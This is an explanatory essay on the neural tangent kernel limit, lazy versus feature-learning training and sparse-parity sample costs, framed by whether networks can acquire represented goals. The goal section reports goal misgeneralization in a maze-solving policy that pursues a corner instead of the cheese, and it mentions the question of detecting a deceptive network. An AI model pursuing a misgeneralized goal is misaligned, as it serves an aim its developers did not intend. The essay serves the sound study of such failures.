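# The neural tangent kernel limit and how neural networks acquire goals

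## Kernels, learned features and what a goal in a network is

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs to a neural network are, based on how the network's output responds to small changes in its parameters. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it and proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, the kernel of a randomly initialized network stays constant throughout training. In this kernel limit, the whole course of training follows from a function that one can write down before training starts. The equations of training, which nobody can solve for most ordinary networks, reduce here to linear algebra.

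A well-known gap in the neural tangent kernel limit is that a network's hidden units, the parts between input and output, do the same thing at the end of training as at the start. This matters to AI safety researchers, who want to know what goals a trained system has and often suppose that a goal is something the network has learned to represent internally. If they are right, the best-understood theory of neural network training leaves out how goals form. Whether this argument works depends on what "feature" and "goal" mean, and people use both words loosely.

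### Networks, gradient descent and features

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x and a long list of parameters θ. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and the output a score for "cat". In the simplest useful design one layer of hidden units stands between the two. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the result. The most common choice of σ, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

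f(x; θ) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

The number of units n is the width, and θ contains all the a's, w's and b's. A deep network feeds one such layer into the next.

The parameters start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them in small steps to reduce a loss, for instance half the squared difference between output and correct label, summed over the training examples. At each step, it calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

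Before training, the hidden units respond to random combinations of pixels. After training on a video game, some of them may respond wherever the screen shows a coin. "There is a coin here" is then a feature, a property of the input that the hidden units compute. Feature learning means that training changes what the hidden units compute in a way that is useful for the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists a formal definition of features among the field's open problems, but reports agreement that feature learning at least requires the hidden units' activations on a given input to move away from their initial values. The kernel limit does not meet this minimum requirement, so the lack of a formal definition matters less here.

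### The kernel and its prediction formula

Take a network at its starting parameters θ₀ and move the parameters a little. To first order, the output becomes

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that records how strongly the output at x responds to it. The right-hand side is a model in its own right, the linearized network. It is linear in the parameters only. As a function of the input it can bend as much as the original does. The set of functions it can reach by changing θ is its tangent space.

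The NTK is the inner product of two such gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

This product can be called a similarity because it determines how much a gradient step on one input changes the output at another. Suppose the network outputs 0 on a training example x′ whose label is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The step moves the parameters by 0.1 × (1 − 0) times the gradient at x′, which changes the output at some other input x by 0.1 × K(x, x′). If the kernel between the two is 0.8, the output at x rises by 0.08; if it is 0.2, the output rises by 0.02.

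For a network with one hidden layer, Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, works the kernel out as an average over the hidden units. Each unit contributes the product of its activations on the two inputs. With a ReLU it also contributes the inner product of the inputs themselves, weighted by the square of the unit's output weight, provided the unit is active on both. So two inputs count as similar when many of the same random units respond to both. With infinitely many units the average settles at its expected value and no longer depends on which random numbers the network happened to start from. (Kernel theorists call the gradient a "feature map". That is another use of the word: the gradient is a fixed function of the input, and no hidden unit has to compute it.)

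In the kernel limit, K stays constant during training because the change in the network's output is spread over so many parameters that each one barely moves. These small movements also keep the linearized network accurate. Training in this regime is called lazy training. In rich training, by contrast, hidden representations change substantially.

Once K is constant, one can solve for the result. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the solution for squared loss. If the network outputs zero everywhere at the start and training runs to the end, its prediction at a new input x is

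f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ y

Here X are the training inputs and y their labels. K(x,X) is the row of similarities between the new input x and each training input, and K(X,X) is the table of similarities among the training inputs. If the network's initial output f₀ is not zero, the kernel fits y − f₀(X) instead of y, and the prediction is f₀(x) plus that fit.

Two training points are enough to see the formula at work. Give them the labels +1 and −1, a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.2 with each other. The table K(X,X) then has the rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and multiplying its inverse by the labels gives the weights +1.25 and −1.25. A test point with kernel values 0.8 to the first training point and 0.3 to the second gets

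1.25 × 0.8 − 1.25 × 0.3 = 1.25 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.625

The prediction is positive because the test point is more similar to the positive example. The weights are 1.25 rather than 1 because the training points overlap. Each point shifts the prediction at the other toward the wrong label by a fifth of its weight, so the prediction at the first point is 1.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 1, which matches its label.

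Each prediction is a weighted sum of the test point's similarities to the training examples, and those similarities are fixed before training begins. The labels affect only the weights. Changing the second label to +1 changes the test prediction to 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92, but the test point's similarities to the two examples are still 0.8 and 0.3. Training can only reweight the examples to fit their labels, so the network cannot learn that two inputs it initially treated as alike are different in kind.

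The kernel also determines how fast the network learns. After training for time t with learning rate η, the prediction for the test point is 0.625 × (1 − e^(−0.8ηt)). If the two labels had agreed, the 0.8 in the exponent would have been 1.2. In general, learning is faster when inputs with high kernel similarity have similar labels.

Lee and colleagues also compared linearized networks with real ones of finite width and found that the two made very similar predictions, including for a wide residual network, a practical image-recognition design. So the formula describes actual systems to some extent, at least on the tasks they tried. But it describes their outputs, and the question about goals may be about something else.

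### A goal in behavior and a goal inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of "goal". A system's behavioral objective is what it appears to optimize, judging by its behavior alone. Arguably everything has one, even a bottle cap, which optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A mesa-objective is one that a system actively uses internally when it searches among possible outputs.

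Slightly different definitions suit the question about kernels. A behavioral goal is an outcome that a system's behavior steers toward across many situations, whatever happens inside the system. Requiring many situations excludes a bottle cap, which does not screw itself back on after it is removed. A represented goal is an internal variable that encodes an outcome and whose value determines what the system steers toward. This definition is less demanding than that of a mesa-objective because it does not require search.

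Some systems are designed to represent goals explicitly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of PlaNet, an agent that generates many possible action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with a learned model of its environment, and scores the outcomes with a learned reward model. If the reward model has learned to identify desirable outcomes robustly, those outcomes are the agent's goals, and the reward model is the component that represents them. If the reward model is biased, improving the environment model makes the problem worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong outcomes.

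Most networks have no component labeled "reward model", and the paper leaves open how far they plan toward goals represented implicitly. The clearest evidence that a network can acquire a represented goal without anyone building it in comes from a network that solves mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. The network was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which during training was always in or near the top right corner of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Going to the corner is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a network in a new situation competently pursues an aim that matched the intended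 one only during training.

The researchers then looked inside the network, at a stage about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. They picked out by eye eleven channels that were active where the cheese was. When they set just one of the stage's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to a large positive value, the network often headed for the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. In a second test, on 200 mazes, they replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

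This is very close to a variable whose value determines where the system goes, though the match is partial. The 11% means the channels carry something besides the position of the cheese. The edit was less effective for some places in the maze, and moving the actual cheese redirected the network more strongly than any edit did, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking machinery the researchers had not found. The pull toward the corner also persisted. A real network can represent several goals, which can be redundant and depend on context.

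The maze also shows why represented goals are a concern. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) says that goal representations control rational behavior and combine with other representations, above all with knowledge of the world. A network that represents the location of the cheese separately from the location of the walls can use all its skill at mazes to reach a new target as soon as the first variable changes.

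Behavior alone often cannot settle whether such a variable exists. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small grid worlds toward a goal square. One version included a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. This could reflect a second goal, a habit learned from text in which keys matter, or simple error. Failure is just as ambiguous, because an agent that does not reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes, small classifiers that read information out of a model's activations, and recovered a coarse map of the grid with the approximate position of the goal. The probes show that the activations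 contain this information, but showing that the model uses it to choose its moves requires an intervention of the kind Mini and colleagues made.

### The argument, and what escapes it

With both senses of "goal" in hand, the argument is short.

1. In the kernel limit, hidden representations do not change during training.
2. Acquiring a represented goal is a change in hidden representations.
3. So the kernel limit cannot describe how a network acquires a represented goal.

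The second step does not hold for behavioral goals. Whether a system has a behavioral goal depends on its outputs, and in the kernel limit the outputs change as much as needed to fit the labels. Given enough data, a network in this limit can fit any behavior. An infinitely wide network with frozen hidden units could learn to walk to the cheese every time if it were trained on enough solved mazes, even though none of its units would have learned to track cheese.

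Jacot and colleagues remark that although each hidden unit changes less as the network widens, the collective change is significant, and the lower layers do contribute to learning. This collective change does not seem to give the network a goal, however, because in the limit it leaves the similarities between inputs, as the hidden layer computes them, unchanged. Lee and colleagues measured how much these similarities changed over training in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 handwritten digits, and the change shrank roughly in proportion to one over the width. Inputs that the hidden layer did not group together at the start remain ungrouped, so "there is cheese here" does not become a feature that the rest of the network can use.

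The second step also doesn't cover every way of having a represented goal, because it assumes that the relevant variable was absent at the start. If a random network already contained that variable, training could use it without changing any hidden unit. The kernel can also be computed from an already trained network instead of a random one, in which case the gradients reflect whatever features the earlier training produced.

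The claim that the limit can fit any behavior rests on universal approximation. The classical theorem, as Halverson sets it out, states that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region as closely as one likes. It does not specify how many units are needed or guarantee that gradient descent will find the right parameters. In the kernel limit, there is such a guarantee for a finite set of training examples. Jacot and colleagues proved that for inputs on a sphere and any σ that is not a polynomial, the limiting kernel is positive definite, so for any distinct inputs K(X,X) has an inverse and training fits any labels.

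Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, determined which functions the kernel can represent between and beyond the training points, again on a sphere. The kernel can approximate every continuous function if the network has biases, or if it has at least three layers and a σ that is neither even nor odd. If σ is a polynomial of degree m, however, the kernel of an L-layer network can represent only polynomials of degree up to m^(L−1). A two-layer ReLU network without biases is limited to linear functions and to functions that take the same value at x and at −x, so it cannot learn the product of three coordinates from any amount of data. Both designs are unusual, and adding biases to the ReLU network removes its limitation.

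A network can be a universal approximator with or without learning features, so universality does not explain why the kernel limit learns none. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian (2019), in *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation*, proved that a linearized network can approximate any continuous function while its weights move only microscopically and its hidden activations stay mostly unchanged. Infinitely wide networks of the same design remain universal but do learn features if one scales down the last layer more strongly, as Simon and colleagues explain. Feature learning affects how a network reaches one of the functions it can approximate, and so how much width and data it needs.

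A linearized network may need to be much wider than an ordinary one to approximate the same function. Ji and colleagues prove that a width growing roughly as 1/δ^(10d) is sufficient for the linearized network, where d is the number of input dimensions and δ is the distance over which the target function stays nearly constant. Nearly the same proof gives 1/δ^(2d) for an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer. With two input dimensions and δ = 0.1, these widths are 10²⁰ and 10⁴, ignoring other factors. Neither width is shown to be necessary, and a better proof might lower the first. Ji and colleagues left open whether the gap is real.

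A more radical reply accepts the whole argument but denies that it matters. It came up in the comments on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post from a training program for alignment researchers. The post asks what an agent will pursue when its training data cannot distinguish two aims. It looks for the answer in the NTK because the kernel amounts to an explicit prior over functions, and so determines which of the many functions that fit the data the network will tend to learn. One commenter pointed out that Bayesian learning only multiplies a prior by a likelihood. No features form in that calculation, yet with the right prior it would predict exactly how a network generalizes. On this view, a theory of generalization doesn't need to have the same parts as the network it describes.

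Another commenter replied that we can look inside trained networks and see intermediate units come to represent things the task requires, and that training on one task would not help with a related one if those units were idle. They added that any prior good enough to match real networks would probably have to account for these units, explicitly or implicitly. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, and it does not refute the first commenter's point. Someone who only needs to predict what a system will do in a new situation could in principle do so without explaining how its features form. They would still need the right prior, and whether the NTK supplies it is an empirical question.

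The post suggests testing this by computing the kernel between a picture of a lion in the snow and two training pictures, a husky in the snow and a lion in the grass, to see which one the kernel puts closer. The post is less hopeful about larger questions. In the small network it examined, the functions that the kernel favors were mostly sine waves, and there seemed to be no good way to express "is this network deceptive?" as a combination of sine waves.

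## Why the kernel limit freezes features, shown on one small network

In the kernel limit, training leaves the hidden units unchanged because of the factor that scales the network's output. A network small enough to draw on a page shows the effect, so infinite width isn't needed to see it.

### A student with 200 units and a teacher with three

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach devised the experiment in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), and Simon and colleagues reproduced it in a slightly different form. A teacher network with three ReLU units and fixed weights provides the labels. A student network with 200 ReLU units learns to match the teacher's output. The inputs are points in the plane, so each unit's incoming weights form an arrow in the plane, and the unit responds most strongly to inputs in that arrow's direction. The teacher's three arrows are the features of this task.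 If the student learns features, its arrows should end up pointing in the same directions as the teacher's.

The student computes

f(x; θ) = (α/n) × (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x)), with n = 200

where α is a multiplier that the experimenter chooses. With α = 0.1, the student's arrows grow a great deal and gather around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30 they hardly move, and yet the loss falls. So the same 200 units can train richly or lazily, depending on one number.

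Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the random initial weights instead. For a ReLU network without biases, this has the same effect, because doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. Their 200-unit student trained richly when the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 and lazily when it was 2, a 400-fold difference in output scale. In a smaller version, with 20 units and 15 training points, both kinds of student reached a training loss close to zero, so no one could have told from the training loss alone which student had found the teacher's features.

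In the plane, a lazy student's 200 random arrows cover the circle so densely that one usually lies within a degree or two of any direction the teacher might use. The random network already contains the feature, and training only has to use it. This does not carry over to inputs with many dimensions. Chizat and colleagues also trained students of 50 units on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions. These students start with 25 distinct random directions, the closest of which typically lies almost 80° away from a given teacher direction. Their test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it leveled off at the test loss of the linearized network. The researchers also recorded the best test loss at any point during training, to rule out that the lazy students had merely trained for too long.

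### Why a large multiplier means little movement

A model with a single weight shows the cause. Take f = α(w² − 1). This is the output of a ReLU unit on the input 1, with incoming and outgoing weights both equal to w, after subtracting the initial output and multiplying by α. The weight w starts at 1, so f starts at 0. If the label is 1, training has to bring w² to 1 + 1/α. When α = 30, w only has to move from 1 to about 1.017, but when α = 0.1, it has to reach about 3.3.

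The kernel of this model is its squared gradient, (2αw)², so it grows during training by the same factor as w². That factor is 1.03 for α = 30 and 11 for α = 0.1. In the lazy case, α = 30, the model reaches its target before its gradient changes much, so the linearized model is accurate throughout training.

Chizat and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. Training with squared loss is lazy if

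κ = (distance from the initial output to the target) × (curvature) / (gradient)²

is much smaller than 1, where the curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the example, κ is 1/(2α), or 0.017 for α = 30 and 5 for α = 0.1. A larger multiplier scales up the curvature and the gradient equally, but the gradient enters squared. The multiplier must not blow up the initial output at the same time, so the researchers often started their students with pairs of units whose outputs cancel. A small κ guarantees laziness, but a large one does not exclude it.

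The criterion is not specific to neural networks or to large models. Chizat and colleagues also applied the multiplier to VGG-11, a standard image-recognition network, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a widened version with the multiplier set to ten million, the units were active on the same images after training as before, and the network classified 61.7% of test images correctly, against 89.7% with ordinary training. Frozen features do not explain the whole gap. The lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, because its kernel made it learn some patterns so slowly that training ended before it had fitted them.

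### How width does the same

In the kernel limit nobody sets a large multiplier by hand. The width supplies one. Take the network with one hidden layer and scale its output by 1/√n:

f(x; θ) = (1/√n) × (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x))

The initial weights are random numbers of size around 1. A sum of n terms with random signs grows like √n, because the terms mostly cancel. The output is divided by √n so that its initial size stays around 1 however wide the network is.

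Now take one gradient step on a training example x′ with label y. Write r for the error y − f(x′; θ), η for the learning rate, and σ′ for the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The step changes the weights of unit i by

Δaᵢ = ηr × σ(wᵢ·x′)/√n

Δwᵢ = ηr × aᵢσ′(wᵢ·x′)x′/√n

Everything on the right has an ordinary size except 1/√n, so each unit moves by roughly 1/√n. On its way to the output, this movement picks up the factor 1/√n again. One unit therefore changes the output by about 1/n, and all n units together change it by

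Δf(x) ≈ ηr × (1/n) × Σᵢ [σ(wᵢ·x)σ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ²σ′(wᵢ·x)σ′(wᵢ·x′)(x·x′)] = ηr × K(x, x′)

The random signs that canceled in the initial output don't cancel here, because aᵢ enters squared. A unit with a negative outgoing weight moves the opposite way from a unit with a positive one, and the two push the output in the same direction. So n effects of size 1/n add up to a change of order one:

| Width n | Movement of each unit | Its effect on the output | All n effects together |
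|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The formula for Δf also explains why the kernel stays put. The kernel is an average over units, with 1/n in front of the sum. If every unit moves by 1/√n, each term of the average changes by about 1/√n, and so the average can't change by much more than that. The output has only 1/√n in front of its sum, so the same small movements count √n times as much there. With a million units the output can change by 1 while the kernel changes by a thousandth or less. (The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so a few terms change abruptly. But a movement of 1/√n carries only about that fraction of the units across the jump.)

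In practice the kernel is even more stable. In the digit experiment of Lee and colleagues, which ran for 131,072 steps, the incoming and outgoing weights changed by about 1/√n relative to their size, while the kernel changed by an amount closer to 1/n. The formulas above show why for a network with one hidden layer. To first order, the change in each unit's term of the kernel is proportional to aᵢ rather than aᵢ², so the signs are again random and most of the change cancels.

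### Why the features stay frozen until training ends

It is easy to bound how far a unit moves in one step, but training takes many steps. Each move slightly changes the unit's gradient, which might make the unit move faster at the next step, until it has moved a long way.

Jacot and colleagues ruled this out. They added the size of a unit's weights to the size of its activation, and showed that this total grows no faster than a constant times the total itself, times the current error, divided by √n. This bound allows exponential growth, but the exponent is proportional to the error accumulated over training, divided by √n. With squared loss the error never increases, so the accumulated error over any fixed training time is bounded, and the exponent is nearly zero for a wide enough network. The same argument applies layer by layer to deeper networks. So for any fixed depth and training time,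 the kernel stays as close as one likes to its limiting value throughout training if the network is wide enough.

Experiments in "Neural Tangent Kernel: Convergence and Generalization in Neural Networks" also show that the kernel changes less in wider networks. After 200 steps, the kernel of a four-layer network with 500 units per layer had visibly grown, while with 10,000 units per layer it stayed almost fixed. The narrower networks also seemed to learn faster, perhaps because a larger kernel acts like a higher learning rate.

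A guarantee for a fixed time does not cover training until the loss reaches zero, which could take arbitrarily long. It can be extended to unlimited time because the error shrinks exponentially. In the example with two training points and labels +1 and −1, the error at each point starts at 1 and decays as e^(−0.8ηt). Added up over unlimited time and multiplied by the learning rate, it comes to 1/0.8 = 1.25, which is the weight that the prediction formula gave each example. Each unit therefore receives only a finite push however long training runs, and dividing that push by √n makes it arbitrarily small for large enough n.

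The error decays exponentially only if the kernel stays nearly constant, so this reasoning seems circular. Chizat and colleagues resolved the problem for squared loss and other strongly convex losses. In a region around the starting point, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, which sets the slowest rate of learning, keeps at least a quarter of its initial value. While the parameters are in this region, the error decays exponentially, which limits how far the parameters can move. If the multiplier is large enough, they can't move far enough to leave the region. Lee and colleagues proved a counterpart for width, showing that below a critical learning rate, a wide enough network stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearized version throughout training.

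Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is not strongly convex, so this argument for unlimited time does not cover it. Chizat and colleagues' guarantee for a fixed time covers cross-entropy because it does not require convexity.

### The same width with free features

A very wide network can still learn features if its output is divided by n instead of √n, so width alone does not freeze them. If it did, every sufficiently wide network would be a kernel method, and large models would be less able to form goals than small ones.

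Suppose every unit moves a distance δ in the direction that helps. With 1/n in front of the sum, the n movements change the output by n × δ/n = δ, so an output change of order one needs a δ of order one at any width. With 1/√n in front, the same movements change the output by √n × δ, so a δ of order 1/√n is enough. The gradient for each weight is smaller under the 1/n scaling, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n, but no learning rate lets the network fit its labels without moving its units a distance of order one.

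The student network of Simon and colleagues can be placed on this scale. Its factor was α/n, so α = 1 gives the 1/n scaling, and α = √200, or about 14, gives the 1/√n scaling at a width of 200. Their lazy student had α = 30, the value for a kernel-scaled network with 900 units. Their rich student had α well below 1.

Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings in the 100-dimensional version of the task. As they widened the student, its test loss became high under the 1/√n scaling but stayed close to zero under the 1/n scaling.

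Lee and colleagues had credited the linear behavior to width rather than to a particular scaling, because they found it in two setups. In one, the factor 1/√n multiplies the weights, as above. In the other, which is standard in practice, the initial weights are themselves scaled by 1/√n. But in both setups each unit contributes about 1/√n to the output at the start, so the comparison could not show what happens under 1/n scaling. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that both setups lead to a kernel limit once the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable.

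Chizat and colleagues themselves point out a better reason for the 1/√n scaling. In very wide networks with several hidden layers, independent random weights practically have to be this size, or the gradients vanish or explode at the start of training. Yang and Hu's solution keeps that size for the hidden layers and shrinks only the last layer's weights further, to 1/n.

For networks with one hidden layer, the infinite-width limit of the 1/n scaling is the mean-field limit. It describes the units as a population whose distribution shifts during training, as one can describe a gas without following each molecule. Yang and Hu extended it to any depth with their maximal update parametrization, which sets the initial size and learning rate of every layer so that all weights change as much as they can without training becoming unstable. In both limits, the infinitely wide network's output starts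 at exactly zero, and its hidden units learn features. Simon and colleagues report that theorists now widely accept this.

Yang and Hu also considered every way of scaling the initial weights and learning rates by powers of the width. They proved that, excluding scalings for which training diverges or has no effect, every infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent for a training time that does not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) finds the same split for adaptive optimizers, which rescale each parameter's update and which most large models use. For these optimizers, the counterpart of the kernel limit is a nonlinear version of it, in which pretraining is just as futile.

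So the argument about goals applies to one way of taking the infinite-width limit. It gives no reason to think that a very wide network cannot acquire a represented goal.

### Finite width, depth and the learning rate

Real networks have finite width, and one might hope to account for this by adding corrections to the kernel limit, which serves as a solvable starting point. The leading corrections are of order 1/n in the network above. With them included, the kernel drifts during training in a direction that depends on the network's errors, which is a weak form of feature learning.

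Such corrections describe networks that are already close to the kernel limit. They don't describe the rich student, whose arrows turn to the teacher's directions and grow to several times their original length. The corrections also shrink as networks grow, so if finite width were the source of feature learning in practice, larger models would learn fewer features. Simon and colleagues describe a common but unproven belief among theorists that practical networks are noisy approximations of infinite ones, and that being finite usually hurts performance but saves computation. On that view, the infinite network that a practical one approximates must learn features.

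Deeper networks must be wider to come equally close to the kernel limit, because small departures from the limit compound from layer to layer. A network with 100 layers, for example, has to be much wider than one with four. The constancy theorem fixes the number of layers and lets the widths grow. If depth grows along with width, the departures may not vanish, and the result depends on the ratio of depth to width. Simon and colleagues list this ratio among the well-studied quantities for networks without residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. For networks with residual connections, the result also depends on how strongly one scales down each layer's contribution.

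The learning rate matters as well, since the guarantee that Lee and colleagues gave holds only below a critical value. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained finite networks at different learning rates and tracked how well the empirical kernel matched the labels. Their measure is

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖)

where K is the table of similarities among the training inputs, y is the list of labels, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. In the example with two points, labels +1 and −1 and a similarity of 0.2, the alignment is 0.55. If training changed the similarity to −0.5, it would rise to 0.95. The kernel would then treat the two points as opposites, which a fixed kernel can never learn to do.

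Jiang and colleagues trained a four-layer network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. In both, the alignment increased during training, and it increased more at higher learning rates, even though they stopped all runs at about the same loss. Much of the increase came in bursts. At high learning rates, training repeatedly reaches regions where the loss surface is too sharply curved for the step size, then moves back to flatter ones. In one run of the four-layer network, the alignment rose by 0.029 during the six steps of one such move to a flatter region, then fell by 0.021 over the next fifteen steps as the curvature increased again. Two networks with the same width, starting point and final loss can therefore differ in how far their features have moved.

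### What theorists still use the kernel limit for

Simon and colleagues conclude that the NTK limit is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study, because hidden representations barely change in it. Their conclusion carries some weight because one of them, Arthur Jacot, introduced the NTK. They add that linearized networks often need far more data than real ones, so theories based on them are too pessimistic. They also point out that these theories avoid the hard part of optimization, since a linearized network with squared loss has no bad local minima. Zhao (2026) similarly argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why wide networks converge and still fail to explain feature learning.

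Simon and colleagues credit the limit with several successes. It shows how a network's architecture determines which functions it learns easily, because the architecture fixes the kernel. It accurately predicts a linearized network's average test error for any target function, given the structure of the data. It helps explain why networks tend to pick up simple patterns that generalize. It also reproduces two effects of scale: double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows, and scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power of the amount of data or the model's size.

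They also cite recent evidence that language models stay close to a linearized regime during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. The kernel in fine-tuning comes from a trained network, not a random one, so this evidence does not conflict with their conclusion about the limit.

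## What a fixed kernel costs in learning sparse rules and recognizing images

A network in the kernel limit can fit any set of labels, but it may need far more examples than an ordinary network to predict new labels well. The difference is huge for some rules that depend on only a few of many inputs, and much smaller for recognizing ordinary photographs.

### Three bits out of fifty

Suppose each input is a list of 50 random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of these bits. Computer scientists call such a rule a sparse parity. The learner sees inputs and labels but does not know which three bits matter, so there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate rules.

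Very few examples are enough to identify the right rule if we check all 19,600. A wrong rule matches the label on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the wrong rules that remain. After 25 examples, the chance that any wrong rule survives is less than one in a thousand.

Kernel methods need thousands of examples, and *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a short proof that holds for every kernel. Each prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the n training examples, so every function a kernel method can learn lies in a space of at most n dimensions. The kernel and the training inputs determine this space, and the labels determine only which function in it the method produces.

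Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so one can picture the 19,600 candidates as arrows of length one, all at right angles to each other. The method's space has to pass close to the correct arrow, whichever one that is. With two arrows and a one-dimensional space, the space can lie along one arrow and miss the other completely, or it can lie halfway between them and capture half of each (measured by squared length). The captured shares add up to 1 in both cases. In general, a space of n dimensions captures shares that add up to at most n, so the average share per rule is at most n/19,600. What the space does not capture remains as error. To guarantee a mean squared error of at most ε on every candidate rule, a kernel method therefore needs

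n ≥ (1 − ε) × 19,600

examples. On this scale, always answering zero gives an error of 1. Bringing the error down to 0.1 takes at least 17,640 examples, and with 1,000 examples the average error is still about 0.95 or more.

A kernel can beat the bound for one rule by doing worse on the others. The kernel K(x, x′) = (x₁x₂x₃) × (x′₁x′₂x′₃) learns the parity of the first three bits from a single example, but it can't learn any other parity, and choosing it requires already knowing which three bits matter. The NTK of a fully connected network, averaged over its random starting weights, treats all bits alike, so it does equally badly on every triple. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) describes this using the kernel's eigenvalues, which determine how fast it learns each pattern. The eigenvalue for a parity of k bits out of d is of order 1/dᵏ.

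Hsu points out that the bound still holds if the learner can choose all its inputs in advance and then ask for their labels. With the same freedom, other algorithms can learn parities of k bits from a number of examples that grows only with k and the logarithm of d.

### Why a staircase is easier to learn than a parity

Sparse parities are hard for ordinary networks too. A gradient is an average over the training data, so theorists estimate what gradient descent can do by studying learners whose only information is averages with small errors. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a result by Kou and colleagues that such learners need on the order of dᵏ⁻¹ examples to learn a parity of k of d bits. For three bits out of 50, that is about 2,500, ignoring constants. Applying this result to gradient descent is heuristic, so it gives an estimate of what networks need,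 not a proven minimum. If the estimate is right, a network that learns features needs at most about a factor of d fewer examples on a pure parity than a fixed kernel does.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak and colleagues, 2022), a variety of networks learned sparse parities, and their error stayed flat for a long time before it suddenly dropped. Barak and colleagues proved that the networks were making steady progress during the flat stretch rather than searching at random. The gradient was slightly larger for the relevant bits, and training amplified this difference long before the error fell. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) predicts how much data a network needs before the drop occurs. The basic version gets the onset roughly right, and a version with one additional set of variables reproduces both its location and its sharpness.

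The advantage of trained networks is much larger if the rule gives partial credit. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two labels that depend on the same three bits:

parity: y = x₁x₂x₃

staircase: y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either the staircase or the parity. A network with one hidden layer, trained under the 1/n scaling that allows feature learning, needs only on the order of d examples to learn the staircase, but it cannot learn the parity with that many.

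The first steps of training show why. Take a hidden unit with outgoing weight a, a smooth σ in place of the ReLU, and all incoming weights at zero. While the network's output is still close to zero, gradient descent moves the weight on bit j in proportion to

a × average of [ y × xⱼ × σ′(w·x) ]

Since w is zero, σ′ has the same value on every input, so the first change in weight j depends only on the correlation between the label and bit j. With the parity label, this correlation is zero for all 50 bits, including the three that matter, so no weight moves. With the staircase label, it is 1 for the first bit and 0 for the other 49, so the unit starts to respond only to the first bit.

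The unit can now learn the second bit, because the slope of σ varies with the first bit and is roughly σ′(0) + σ″(0)w₁x₁. The average for the second bit therefore contains the term σ″(0)w₁ × average of [y × x₁x₂]. The staircase includes x₁x₂, so the average of [y × x₁x₂] is 1 and the weight on the second bit begins to grow. Once the unit responds to both bits, it can learn the third in the same way, through the term x₁x₂x₃.

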